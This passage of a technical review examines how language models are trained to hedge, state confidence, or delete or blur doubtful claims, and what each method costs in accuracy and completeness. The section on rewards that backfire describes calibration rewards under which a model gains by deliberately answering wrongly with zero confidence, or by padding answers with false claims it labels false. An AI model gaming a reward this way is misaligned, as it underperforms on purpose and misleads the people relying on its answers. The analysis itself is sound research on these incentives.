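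LoGU does well compared with the simple instruction. It left more correct claims and fewer errors for both models on WildHallu and for Llama 3 on LongFact. Mistral's LongFact answers had 21.8 correct claims with LoGU and 14.2 with the instruction, but slightly more errors (2.1 compared with 1.9). On Bios, LoGU kept fewer correct claims than the instruction but removed far more errors. LoGU therefore usually gives more complete answers than asking for hedges in the prompt, though less complete ones than the original, unhedged answers.

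### Why the result depends on the questions

The sets differ mainly in how many of the original claims were false. In Mistral's biographies, false claims outnumbered true ones, so even cutting claims at random would have removed more errors than facts. Its LongFact answers had about six true claims for every false one, so a model has to be very selective to avoid removing more facts than errors.

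| Mistral | False claims in original answers | Share of false claims removed | Share of true claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 61% | 77% | 31% |
| LongFact | 14% | 54% | 23% |
| WildHallu | 29% | 58% | 9% |

On LongFact, the trained model removed false claims at more than twice the rate of true ones, but it still removed more true claims (6.6) than false ones (2.5). On WildHallu, it distinguished false claims from true ones much better.

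Yang and colleagues say the biographies became shorter because the originals contained many false claims. This is a fair defence for Mistral, since errors made up about four-fifths of the net reduction in asserted claims. It is weaker for Llama 3, because about half the claims in its original biographies were true and it lost 45% of its correct claims.

The paper argues that answers for LongFact and WildHallu stayed about as long and contained nearly as many claims. Mistral's total, including hedges, fell only from 33.0 to 29.2 on LongFact and from 29.1 to 26.9 on WildHallu. This supports completeness in a weaker sense, where an answer covers a point even if it only says that the model doesn't know it. Readers do gain something from such a statement, and people who rated the answers found moderately hedged ones the most helpful, but the fact itself is still missing.

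A count of claims is a poor guide to coverage, even in answers without hedges. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist of the information each answer should contain and used it to score models trained with different rewards. One reward gave credit for answers without unsupported sentences, for the number of supported sentences, and for beating an earlier answer in a comparison. Training with this reward raised the number of claims in Qwen3-4B's answers from 16.0 to 19.9, but coverage of the checklist fell from 0.459 to 0.418.

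Rewarding the model only for avoiding unsupported sentences caused a larger loss of completeness. Coverage fell to 0.334 and the number of claims to 11.7, while the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%. Wang and colleagues did not test hedges, but the incentive resembles the one in LoGU's biographies, where a model can drop false claims without replacing them.

### Where the missing claims went

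An answer can lose a correct claim because the model hedged it or because the model left it out. The published averages do not separate these two cases, but we can roughly estimate the first from UA, the share of hedges that fall on points the model does not know. If a model makes 5.35 hedges per answer and its UA is 54.6%, about 2.4 of those hedges fall on points it knows.

| Mistral | Correct claims lost | Hedges per answer | Hedges on known points |
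|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 5.4 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| LongFact | 6.6 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| WildHallu | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

On WildHallu, misplaced hedges could account for nearly all of the loss. On Bios and LongFact they account for less than half, which suggests that the model left out most of the missing claims instead of hedging them. It seems to have treated most errors in biographies the same way, since Mistral made 21.4 fewer errors per biography but added only about five hedges on points it did not know.

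This estimate depends on several assumptions. The trained model may have replaced some of the original claims with different ones. One hedge can replace several claims, and UA excludes hedges that are too vague to test. Some sentences are also hard to classify. In a published example about Aegon the Conqueror, a character in George R. R. Martin's novels, the original answer correctly gave his year of birth as 27 BC. After the first stage of training, the model said it did not know when he was born. After the second, it gave the year again but added that it was not sure exactly when he was born. A checker could count that sentence as a correct claim, a hedge or both.

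UA's use of short questions adds another source of error, because a model that answers a short question correctly may still get the same fact wrong in a long answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave 16 models, most similar in size to LoGU's, 600 long questions that each combined five short ones, and also asked the short ones separately.

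A model answered both the short and the long question correctly, or both incorrectly, on only 73–78% of the facts. In most other cases, it answered the short question correctly and the long one incorrectly. Accuracy in long answers also fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

UA counts hedges as mistakes even on facts that a model gets right only in short answers, so the table's estimates of hedges on known points probably overstate how many true claims were hedged. If so, silent omission would account for a larger share of the loss. Less often, a model fails the short question but would have been right in the long answer, and UA counts the hedge as correct even though it deprived the reader of a true statement.

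After this training, a model seems to hedge known facts when the question asks for them by name and to leave them out when it doesn't. UNCLE's results for the LoGU recipe, by Yang and colleagues, allow a similar estimate per 100 requested points. Mistral stated about 46 known points correctly before training and 36 after it, and it hedged nearly all of the points it lost. Llama 3 fell from about 50 to 35, with roughly ten of the lost points hedged and five wrong or missing.

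### Which parts of the method matter

Yang and colleagues also tested variations of their training method. For these comparisons, they report accuracy and UA but, with one exception, not error counts, so the results give little information about completeness.

One variation omits the first stage and trains models with DPO alone. These models had lower UA than those trained with the full method in all six comparisons, by 4 to 10 points, and Yang and colleagues write that they do not express uncertainty effectively. Yet they were more accurate in three of the six. On Bios, for example, Llama 3's accuracy was 74.8% with DPO alone and 71.4% with the full method. If the DPO-only models also hedged less often, most of their gain in accuracy must have come from making fewer doubtful statements. Hedging may therefore contribute less to LoGU's accuracy than its name suggests.

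Changing the target ratio of hedges had modest effects. After the first stage alone, Mistral's accuracy on Bios was 54.5% with a ratio of 0.2 and 47.0% with a ratio of 0.8. On LongFact it stayed between 87.3% and 88.6%. The ratio mattered less on LongFact because its answers contain so few false claims that, under the formula for the ratio, a target of 0.2 already allows GPT-4o to rewrite nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues did not test ratios below 0.2.

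The first stage alone also left Mistral with more correct claims than the full method did. On WildHallu, it raised correct claims from 20.8 to 21.9 and cut errors from 8.3 to 5.7, the kind of result advocates of hedging promise. On LongFact, it left 24.9 correct claims, about three more than the full method, and one more error. The second stage removed more errors on every set, but it also removed more correct claims.

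Another experiment trained Llama 3 on data made from Mistral's mistakes. Unlike the others, it includes error counts. After both training stages, Llama 3's accuracy was two to three points lower than with its own data, and it made somewhat more errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model needs examples based on its own knowledge. But Llama 3 kept most of the improvement when trained on Mistral's data, and by the formula above it kept more correct claims on Bios (13.2 instead of 12.1) and LongFact (28.1 instead of 25.4). Much of what it learned must therefore apply to small models in general, for example that they often get exact dates wrong. Dates made up 39% of the hedges in Llama 3's biographies and 26% in Mistral's.

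A model that learns to hedge on dates in general will also hedge on some it could have stated correctly. Yona and colleagues warned about this kind of shortcut, and these results are consistent with one but do not prove it.

The last comparison used two methods that require no training. Both score each claim in Mistral's original answer, then have GPT-4 rewrite the least certain 10% as hedges. One uses the probability the model gives to the claim being true. The other uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning across repeated attempts. Accuracy on Bios was 45.1% with the probability score and 41.7% with semantic entropy, far below LoGU's 65.4%.

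The comparison favours LoGU, because hedges made up 25% of the claims in its biographies and it dropped many others. Even if every rewritten claim had been false, removing 10% of the claims from the original biographies would have raised accuracy only to about 43%. The 45.1% is slightly above this limit, so the rewriting presumably changed other claims too. Semantic entropy had a higher UA on Bios than LoGU, 83.1% compared with 80.7%. A fairer test would have let each method withdraw the same number of claims and then counted the correct ones that remained.

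### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the LoGU experiment and measured recall directly. Yang and colleagues could have measured it on ASQA, which, unlike the three main datasets, has reference answers.

*LoVeC*, which trains models to give numerical confidence, leaves LoGU out of its comparisons on the grounds that hedges in words do not suit automated quantitative comparison. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) measure recall against a list of reference claims and plot it against accuracy, but they also leave out LoGU.

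*Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an outside test of the idea. The researchers first took a set of human-written training answers and removed the claims that Llama 3.1 8B was unsure about. Models trained on the shortened answers were more truthful, but a GPT-4o judge told to disregard truthfulness rated them less helpful. LoGU's training answers leave out false claims rather than uncertain ones, but this shortens them in much the same way.

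Wu and colleagues then left the training answers intact and added a list of the doubtful claims at the end. Models trained this way were about as helpful and truthful as models trained on the plain answers, so the method avoided the loss of content. But the lists were a poor guide to which claims were false. Averaged over true and false claims, the models classified 50.5% to 54.7% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best possible cut-off on the underlying confidence score would have reached only about 62%.

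## Training models to state degrees of confidence

*LoGU* made answers more accurate but usually left them with fewer correct claims, partly because a model that admits it doesn't know a fact leaves that fact out. A model could instead keep the fact and state how likely it is to be right, as in "I am about 60% sure that she was born on 12 March 1974".

Stating a degree of confidence also lets readers decide whether an answer is reliable enough for their purpose. Someone who wants to know roughly how old Brekke is can use a birth date with a 60% chance of being right, while someone engraving a plaque needs one that is almost certain. A model that only says it doesn't know when its confidence is too low has to use the same cut-off for both readers.

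### Calibration through a reader's forecasts

It is hard to define calibration for a paragraph that marks some claims with "I believe", others with a percentage and others with nothing. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, get around this by looking at what a reader concludes from the text. A model receives a request and writes a text *z*. The reader later faces a related question *x*, such as which disease a patient has, and uses the text to give each possible answer a probability. This forecast is f(x, z). The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version, this means that for every probability β,

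P(the reader's top answer is right, given that the reader's confidence in it is β) = β

By this definition, a word such as "probably" can be calibrated for one reader but not for another who interprets it differently. Text can also be calibrated without being informative. For example, a biography that omits the person's birth date can be perfectly calibrated if its readers remain suitably unsure when the person was born.

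Training has two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B writes many answers to the same request, and a stronger language model merges them into one paragraph that expresses more confidence in claims that appear in more of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

R = log f(x, z)_y

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer *y*. Because human readers would be too slow, two trained models stand in for them. One lists the possible answers that the text mentions, and the other gives each a probability. Further terms penalise probabilities that don't add up to 1 and texts that stray too far from what the model wrote after the first stage.

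Because the reward is logarithmic, it is highest on average when the text conveys the model's actual chance of being right. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's preferred one has a 60% chance of being right. If the text leads the reader to a forecast of 60%, the average reward is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 = −0.67. If it leads the reader to a forecast of 90%, the average falls to −0.98.

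Unlike the definition, this reward also encourages the model to include content. If the text omits the correct answer, the simulated reader gives that answer a probability of zero, the worst possible outcome, so listing several candidates is often better than choosing one. In one published example, models were asked for a paragraph about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, which was the silencer. A model trained only for factuality named the Maxim machine gun without hedging. The calibrated model included the correct answer, giving the Maxim gun a 50% chance and the silencer 25%.

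However, the reward for each text depends on only one question from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The model therefore gets no direct reward for including other facts.

The next table compares two versions of Llama 2 7B. The first was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for including the correct answer, and the second was trained with the calibration method. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of forecasts with similar confidence. On the first four sets, a language model made the forecasts and was instructed to ignore its prior knowledge.

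| Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% → 64.7% | 0.367 → 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% → 65.7% | 0.359 → 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% → 56.9% | 0.439 → 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% → 38.9% | 0.620 → 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% → 46.8% | 0.601 → 0.266 |

The large drops in ECE are partly due to an easy baseline. If a model never hedges, its readers are always certain, so its ECE equals its error rate, which on TriviaQA is 1 − 0.633 = 0.367. A model that expressed 63% confidence in every answer there would have an ECE of about zero. The calibrated model did more than that, because its confidence varied widely and broadly matched its accuracy at each level.

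Accuracy on the four quiz and exam sets suggests that the answers did not become less complete. The reader may use only the text, so it is unlikely to answer correctly if the text leaves the answer out. Accuracy here therefore works like recall for a single fact, and it rose slightly on all four sets. Band and colleagues obtained similar results on TriviaQA with human readers.

The results for biographies, which the training did not include, are harder to interpret. Accuracy, measured as the share of claims that are true, as in *FActScore*, rose by seven points. The first training stage alone raised it by almost five points, which Band and colleagues attribute to a higher share of claims that are correct but less precise.

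The example biographies of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne show which details can go missing. The factuality-trained model's version includes his year of birth and dates for his moves between Formula One teams. The calibrated model's version gives no exact dates and includes the words "the details of his career are unclear to me". It also gives his birthplace as either Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. The results tables report accuracy and ECE but not length, number of claims or recall, so we cannot tell how many true details the biographies lost.

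### Scores after each sentence

*LoVeC*, posted in May 2025, trains models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of an answer instead of expressing confidence in the wording. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 80% of WildHallu's entities and tested them on the rest, on biographies, and on a long-answer version of PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

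One of the two training methods used is direct preference optimization (DPO), with pairs of answers that contain exactly the same sentences. The better answer has confidence scores that match a fact-checker's ratings, and the worse one has random wrong scores. The pairs therefore teach the model how to score sentences, not which facts to include. In *LoGU*, by contrast, the two answers in a pair also make different claims.

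The other method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how their rewards compare. If *c* is the confidence stated for a sentence and *f* is the fact-checker's rating, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is

reward = λ × average over sentences of [1 + (f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)) / R]

where λ and R are scaling constants. A false sentence with a score of 0 gets full marks, because the aim is to flag errors, not prevent them. True sentences earn only a small bonus.

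This reward could lead the model to write obvious falsehoods and score them 0, or to leave out doubtful sentences. Under the published code, a true sentence scored 10 gets about 33 points, and a false one scored 0 gets about 32. A sentence with a 60% chance of being entirely true, honestly scored 6, gets only about 28 on average. Because the reward is an average, doubtful sentences lower it.

Neither seems to have happened on WildHallu, where the researchers compared the text before and after training:

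| Llama 3 8B | Words per answer | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 134.3 | 0.72 |
| GRPO | 130.6 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 133.5 | 0.74 |

Length reflects content better here than in *LoGU* because the sentences contain no added hedges. Length and factuality barely changed, so a large loss of true content is unlikely. The model could still have replaced important facts with minor ones or exact dates with vague ones, which only a measure of recall would detect.

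To compare confidence scores fairly, the researchers also had each method score the same fixed texts. The main comparison was with LUQ, which samples several answers and measures how well they agree. The table below gives two figures for confidence and factuality, first the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between them (lower is better), and then their rank correlation (higher is better).

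| Llama 3 8B | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.145 / 0.57 | 0.200 / 0.64 | 0.167 / 0.63 |
| GRPO | 0.057 / 0.57 | 0.085 / 0.65 | 0.113 / 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.060 / 0.60 | 0.090 / 0.66 | 0.096 / 0.63 |

Training cut the Brier score by a third or more but barely improved the correlation. For Llama, the trained model's scores are therefore much closer to the right level than LUQ's, but only slightly better at ranking true sentences above false ones. The trained model was also about 20 times faster than LUQ in a test with Gemma, because it writes its scores along with the answer.

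A score for a whole sentence can't show which part is doubtful. "She was born on 12 March 1974 in Bergen and studied at the University of Oslo" contains one correct detail and two incorrect ones, and a score of 4 would cast equal doubt on all three.

### Hedges that follow the model's own consistency

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, from October 2025, uses no fact-checker at all. Its method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), teaches a model to report how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is true. The researchers build the training data in five steps:

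1. The model answers a question ten times, with the randomness left in.
2. A program splits each answer into assertions. The experiments skip this step because at least 98% of the answers contain only one.
3. The confidence in an assertion is the share of the other answers that do not contradict it.
4. A fixed table turns the confidence into words, such as "possible" for 0.40–0.55, "likely" for 0.55–0.70 and "very likely" for 0.80–0.90. The table draws on research into how people interpret such phrases.
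5. Another language model works the phrase into the answer, or a template adds it at the end, as in "It is likely."

Fine-tuning then uses all ten answers, not just the best one. If six of the model's ten answers name a certain director, six of the ten training answers also name that director, each with a hedge. In principle, the model learns to add hedges without changing which claims its answers contain or how often each claim appears.

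The evidence suggests that the training mostly preserved the content of the models' answers. The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B, the largest model tested, fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of short questions. An answer counted as right if it contained the correct name, however strongly the model hedged it, so these figures measure whether answers kept their correct content.

The researchers also drew 20 answers per PopQA question from the model before and after training, grouped answers with the same meaning, and compared how often each group occurred. The frequencies differed about as much as they did between two sets of answers from the original model. When a template added the hedge at the end, training changed the answers less than prompting the original model to express uncertainty did.

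On PopQA, FUT with hedges written into the sentence raised OLMo's cMFG, which measures how well wording matches internal confidence, from 0.52 to 0.78. Instructing the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. FUT's hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain", so the gain did not come from wording every answer as a fifty-fifty guess.

Some of these hedges give the reader very little information. On PopQA, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, 54% of its answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible" as the hedge. One sampled answer is "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Few readers would treat the name as a useful guess. If such an answer happened to name the right person, the accuracy test would count it as correct even though the sentence denies the truth. "I don't know who directed it" would be more natural and less misleading.

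The experiments cover only short answers, and the researchers leave long ones to future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) later applied FUT to Llama 3.1 8B and found that the wording still did not match the model's confidence when that confidence was low. The paper's own method rewards the model for accurately stating its confidence as a number, then uses a rewriting model to put that number into words. With this method, the wording matched the model's confidence at all levels.

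### Rewards that work and rewards that backfire

Rewarding calibration can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens for questions with a single answer.

Suppose the reward is the Brier penalty alone, −(z − c)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its best choice is to state c = p, which gives an average reward of −p(1 − p). But it can always get 0, the maximum, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

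Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. The average reward for an honest attempt becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right. If the Brier penalty counts double, however, the average is 2p² − p. This is negative when *p* is below 0.5, so the model should deliberately fail every question it would probably get wrong anyway. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier one, the same happens below about 0.65.

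Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each of these rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about a set of documents from which they had randomly removed two.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
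| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the theory predicts, the faulty rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions. On an easier set of mathematics problems, double Brier hardly lowered accuracy.

*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for answering questions from retrieved documents, guards against the same problem by capping the reward for a wrong answer at −1, however little confidence the model states. It scores abstentions separately, based on how often the model's other attempts at the question were right.

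*LoVeC* uses a reward that is risky by these standards, since it is logarithmic with only a small bonus for truth. Yet the trained model's answers stayed as factual as before, and the logarithmic reward gave better calibration than a squared or linear penalty. The model may have had little chance to exploit the reward, because training made only one pass through the data and penalised departures from the original model.

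Long answers create a further problem, because the model also chooses how many claims to make. Liu and Wang tested a reward that gives each claim in a long answer

z + 1 − (z − c)² − ε

where ε is a fixed charge per claim, 0.6 in their main experiments. For a single claim, this is the safe combination of correctness and Brier. But a false claim with zero confidence still earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points, while leaving it out earns nothing. The reward therefore pays for padding, as long as the model labels the padding as false.

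In practice the model failed differently, by becoming confident about nearly all of its claims as training made more of them correct. About 95% of its scores were above 0.9. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, rose only from 0.605 to between 0.608 and 0.621. Liu and Wang explain that the reward applies to the whole answer, so differences in how many claims are right outweigh differences in how well the model scores them.

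They got better results by training confidence and correctness separately. They first used DPO on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence, much as *LoVeC* does, which raised AUROC to 0.648. They then rewarded correct claims without letting that reward affect the confidence scores, and AUROC reached 0.667. The scores still distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones only modestly well. Yona and colleagues calculated that even at an AUROC of 0.71, withholding uncertain answers would mean losing many correct ones.

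Reinforcement learning on calibration alone did not help in Liu and Wang's study, but it worked well in *LoVeC*. The two studies use different rewards, attach scores to different things and measure success differently, so it is unclear why their results differ. DPO on matched texts worked in both, with the added advantage that its training pairs do not reward the model for dropping facts.

### What the methods do to accuracy and content

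| Method | Kind of hedge | Training signal | Effect on accuracy | Effect on coverage | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Words and percentages within the text | Probability a simulated reader gives the correct answer | Up 1–2 points on questions and 7 on biographies, compared with factuality training | Main fact kept; claims in biographies less precise | Length, number of claims, recall |
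| *LoVeC* | Score from 0 to 10 after each sentence | Fact-checker's rating of the sentence | Factuality from 0.72 to 0.73–0.74 | Length nearly unchanged | Recall, number of true claims |
| *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* | Words from "impossible" to "certain" | Agreement among the model's own answers | Down 0.4–3.6 points | Range of answers nearly unchanged | Long answers |

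None of these methods shows the large loss of correct claims that *LoGU* caused on LongFact, but none has been given the same test. *LoVeC* provides the best evidence that long answers keep their content, though that evidence is indirect.

The training in *LoVeC* kept the content of the answers, including the errors. The answers' factuality hardly changed, so a checker that ignores the confidence scores will find about as many false statements as before.

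The usual reply is that stating confidence leaves readers better informed. Yona and colleagues want wording to match confidence "assertion-by-assertion", so that readers can tell which statements to doubt. For example, *LoVeC* includes an answer about stiff person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, with a confidence score for each sentence. Two of the six sentences are false. One attributes the disorder to a lack of dopamine and has a score of 4, and the other recommends antibiotics and has a score of 2. The four correct sentences have scores of 7 to 9, so a reader who ignores everything below 5 avoids both errors and keeps all the correct information.

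Another published answer, about the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling on expert evidence, is less reassuring. One sentence, scored 8, wrongly says that the ruling gave a panel of scientific advisers the job of evaluating such evidence. Another, scored 5, wrongly says that every state had to adopt the ruling's standard. A reader who ignores only sentences scored below 5 would accept both errors. Ignoring everything below 9 would remove both errors and keep the four correct sentences, but in the answer about stiff person syndrome the same cut-off would remove three of the four correct sentences. The scores help in both answers, but no single cut-off suits both, and a reader can't tell in advance which cut-off to use.

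To test the reply properly, researchers would need to count the true and false claims that remain above each possible cut-off. For a cut-off of 8, for instance, they would report how many errors the reader avoids and how many correct statements are left. Averages such as the Brier score and ECE do not provide these numbers.

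## Leaving doubtful claims out or making them vaguer

A system can apply a confidence cut-off itself and delete every claim that scores below it, instead of showing readers the scores and letting them choose a cut-off. It can also make a doubtful claim vaguer so that it is more likely to be true. Either way, readers have no hedges to interpret. Hedging is better only if it gives readers more correct information at the same accuracy.

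### Deleting claims with a guarantee

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced the best-known deletion method in 2024, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from checked examples so that errors on new examples stay below a chosen rate. If α is the error rate a user will accept, the guarantee is

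P(every claim left in the answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The method needs a confidence score for each claim and a set of answers whose claims people have already checked. It has three steps:

1. For each checked answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims.
2. Sort these cut-offs and choose one that is high enough for a share 1 − α of the answers. With 99 answers and α = 0.1, this is the 90th from the bottom.
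3. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below the chosen cut-off.

The guarantee holds on average over new questions, provided they resemble the checked ones.

Suppose the claims about Brekke have these scores: her nationality 0.98, her profession 0.97, the field guide 0.90, her birthplace 0.75, the University of Oslo 0.72, the Svalbard expedition 0.70, the year of the guide 0.55 and her birth date 0.50. A cut-off just above 0.72 would remove all three false claims and only one true one, the expedition. But the method uses the same cut-off for every answer, and it has to be high enough to remove all the false claims from 90% of them. If that cut-off is 0.92, it leaves only "Hanna Brekke is a Norwegian marine biologist" and removes three of the biography's five true claims.

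The share of claims removed depends on how often false claims get high scores, including false claims in other answers. It also depends on the answer's length, because a longer answer is more likely to contain an error.

The guarantee does not cover completeness, so an empty answer would satisfy it. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès later developed an adaptive version that aims to keep answers informative.

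### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

If an answer contains only one claim, deleting it amounts to declining the question. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes the claim less specific instead. In this approach, a vague claim represents a set of possible answers. For example, "She studied at a Norwegian university" covers every university in Norway. Declining is the extreme case, because "I don't know" covers every possible answer.

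To build the sets, the researchers have Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times. A second language model groups answers with the same meaning, and the most common answer becomes the first set. The method then enlarges the set by adding the answers closest in meaning, even if others are more frequent. For the date of Brexit, for example, if the first set contains 2020, the method would add 2019 before 2016. GPT-4o then writes a claim for each set that covers the answers in the set and excludes the others.

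Suppose the 100 answers about Brekke's university are Oslo (45), Bergen (25), Tromsø (20) and Stockholm (10). She actually studied in Tromsø.

| Answers in the set | Sampled answers covered | Claim | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 45 | She studied at the University of Oslo. | No |
| Oslo, Bergen | 70 | She studied in southern Norway. | No |
| Oslo, Bergen, Tromsø | 90 | She studied in Norway. | Yes |
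| All four | 100 | She studied in Scandinavia. | Yes |

GPT-4o tends to ignore answers it identifies as wrong, so the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. One of the researchers checked 53 of the resulting claims by hand. They covered 91% of the intended answers, and 81% of the answers they covered were intended.

The calibration step decides how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues set aside half of the questions for this purpose. For each possible number λ, they test whether the error rate on those questions is low enough to rule out, with statistical confidence, a true rate above a chosen limit ε. Any λ that passes satisfies

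P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

This procedure, called Learn-Then-Test, does not assume that errors fall steadily as λ rises. They might not, because GPT-4o can write a broader claim that does not cover everything the narrower one did. The procedure's guarantee limits the error rate across individual claims, rather than requiring a whole answer to be free of error as Mohri and Hashimoto's does.

On SimpleQA, the set of difficult short questions, Llama's vaguer answers were more accurate than GPT-4o's exact ones, which were right 38.2% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the graders accepted any correct generalisation, so an answer could count as accurate without being useful. Under the grading instructions that Jiang and colleagues used, "Somebody wrote it" counts as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, and so does "Something" when the right answer is a lion.

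They therefore also measured how much information each claim adds:

informativeness = −log P(claim | what the question already says)

The less predictable a claim is, the more information it carries. If all dates are equally likely, giving someone's birthday scores log 365, or about 5.9, while giving only the month scores log 12, or about 2.5. The researchers replaced people's names with "PersonX" so that the model estimating these probabilities could not use what it knew about them. As λ rose, accuracy increased and informativeness fell steadily on both SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Simply telling Llama to make its answers vaguer worked less well, partly because it often replaced names with "someone".

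This measure of lost specificity has two weaknesses. It doesn't account for truth, so an incorrect exact date scores as high as a correct one, and part of the measured loss is false detail that readers are better off without. It also scores any unusual statement as informative. After training on examples from both sets of questions, Llama changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994" at a moderate confidence level. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that his birthday was not a typical or common one, which might count as surprising but tells the reader almost nothing.

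The researchers also applied the trained rewriter to individual claims from biographies, and the share of supported claims rose with the confidence level requested. Because the method rewrites doubtful claims instead of deleting them, the number of claims stays about the same. However, they measured informativeness only on the short questions, so the loss of detail in the biographies is unknown. A count of correct claims would not show this loss, since "born in the 1970s" counts as much as an exact date.

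### Writing to an accuracy target

Deleting claims from a finished answer takes extra computation and can make the text less fluent, so *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to leave doubtful claims out as it writes. In this method, called Factuality-Controlled Generation, the user's request states how confident the model should be in the information it gives, such as 90%. An answer meets that target if at least 90% of its claims are correct.

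The training data come from biographies written by Mistral 7B. GPT-4 splits each biography into claims, and Mistral evaluates whether each one is true. The researchers then delete claims one at a time, starting with those Mistral is least confident about, until the share supported by Wikipedia reaches a target. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a text. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produces 3,302 training examples.

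The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met three of the targets.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the request, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the request, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Adding a target to the request did not help the untrained model. Training helped at all three levels, but at each one more than three-quarters of the answers still missed the target.

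The trained model met the 100% accuracy target more often than the two lower targets, even though any answer that is 100% correct also meets those. A user who wants 80% accuracy is therefore more likely to get it by asking for 100%. Answers to requests for 100% meet the 80% target at least 23.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for answers to requests for 80%. One possible reason is that requests for 100% lead to much shorter answers, which are easier to get entirely right.

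The paper defines informativeness in two ways, so it is hard to tell how much content the answers lost. The introduction describes it as the number of correct claims divided by the answer's length. The metrics section defines it as the total number of claims, "whether correct or not". These definitions can rank the same answers in opposite order. Suppose one biography has 20 claims in 200 words, 12 of them correct, and another has 5 claims in 50 words, all correct. The shorter biography scores higher under the first definition (0.10 correct claims per word compared with 0.06), but the longer one scores higher under the second (20 claims compared with 5).

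The difference matters less when two answers are equally accurate, because the one with more claims also has more correct claims. Gong and colleagues found that, at about 90% accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained more claims than the untrained model's did when the request included a target. They describe the gap as "not large".

### Answering from the reliable parts of the reasoning

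A reasoning model can include a doubtful claim in its reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. *Only Say What You Know* trains models to do this using Calibration-Aware Generation. During training, an automatic fact-checker scores each reasoning step by its share of supported claims and labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revises the original answer to rely only on the reliable steps, leaving out or softening the rest. In a check of 1,000 examples, this revision raised the answers' average accuracy from 67.8% to 79.8%.

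The model learns to write both the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. Smaller models get a second round of training, called distillation, in which a larger model already trained in the method guides them as they write their own answers.

The next table gives averages over five sets of questions. Groups of three figures are for the original model, the model after the main training, and the model after distillation. Recall is the recall part of F1@K, so it stops rising once an answer has *K* correct claims.

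| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1@K | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 → 64.1 → 65.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 → 73.1 | 60.6 → 63.2 → 66.1 | 56% shorter |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 70.8 → 69.7 | 79.4 → 73.1 → 76.8 | 65.6 → 69.1 → 70.6 | 63% shorter |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 | 61% shorter |
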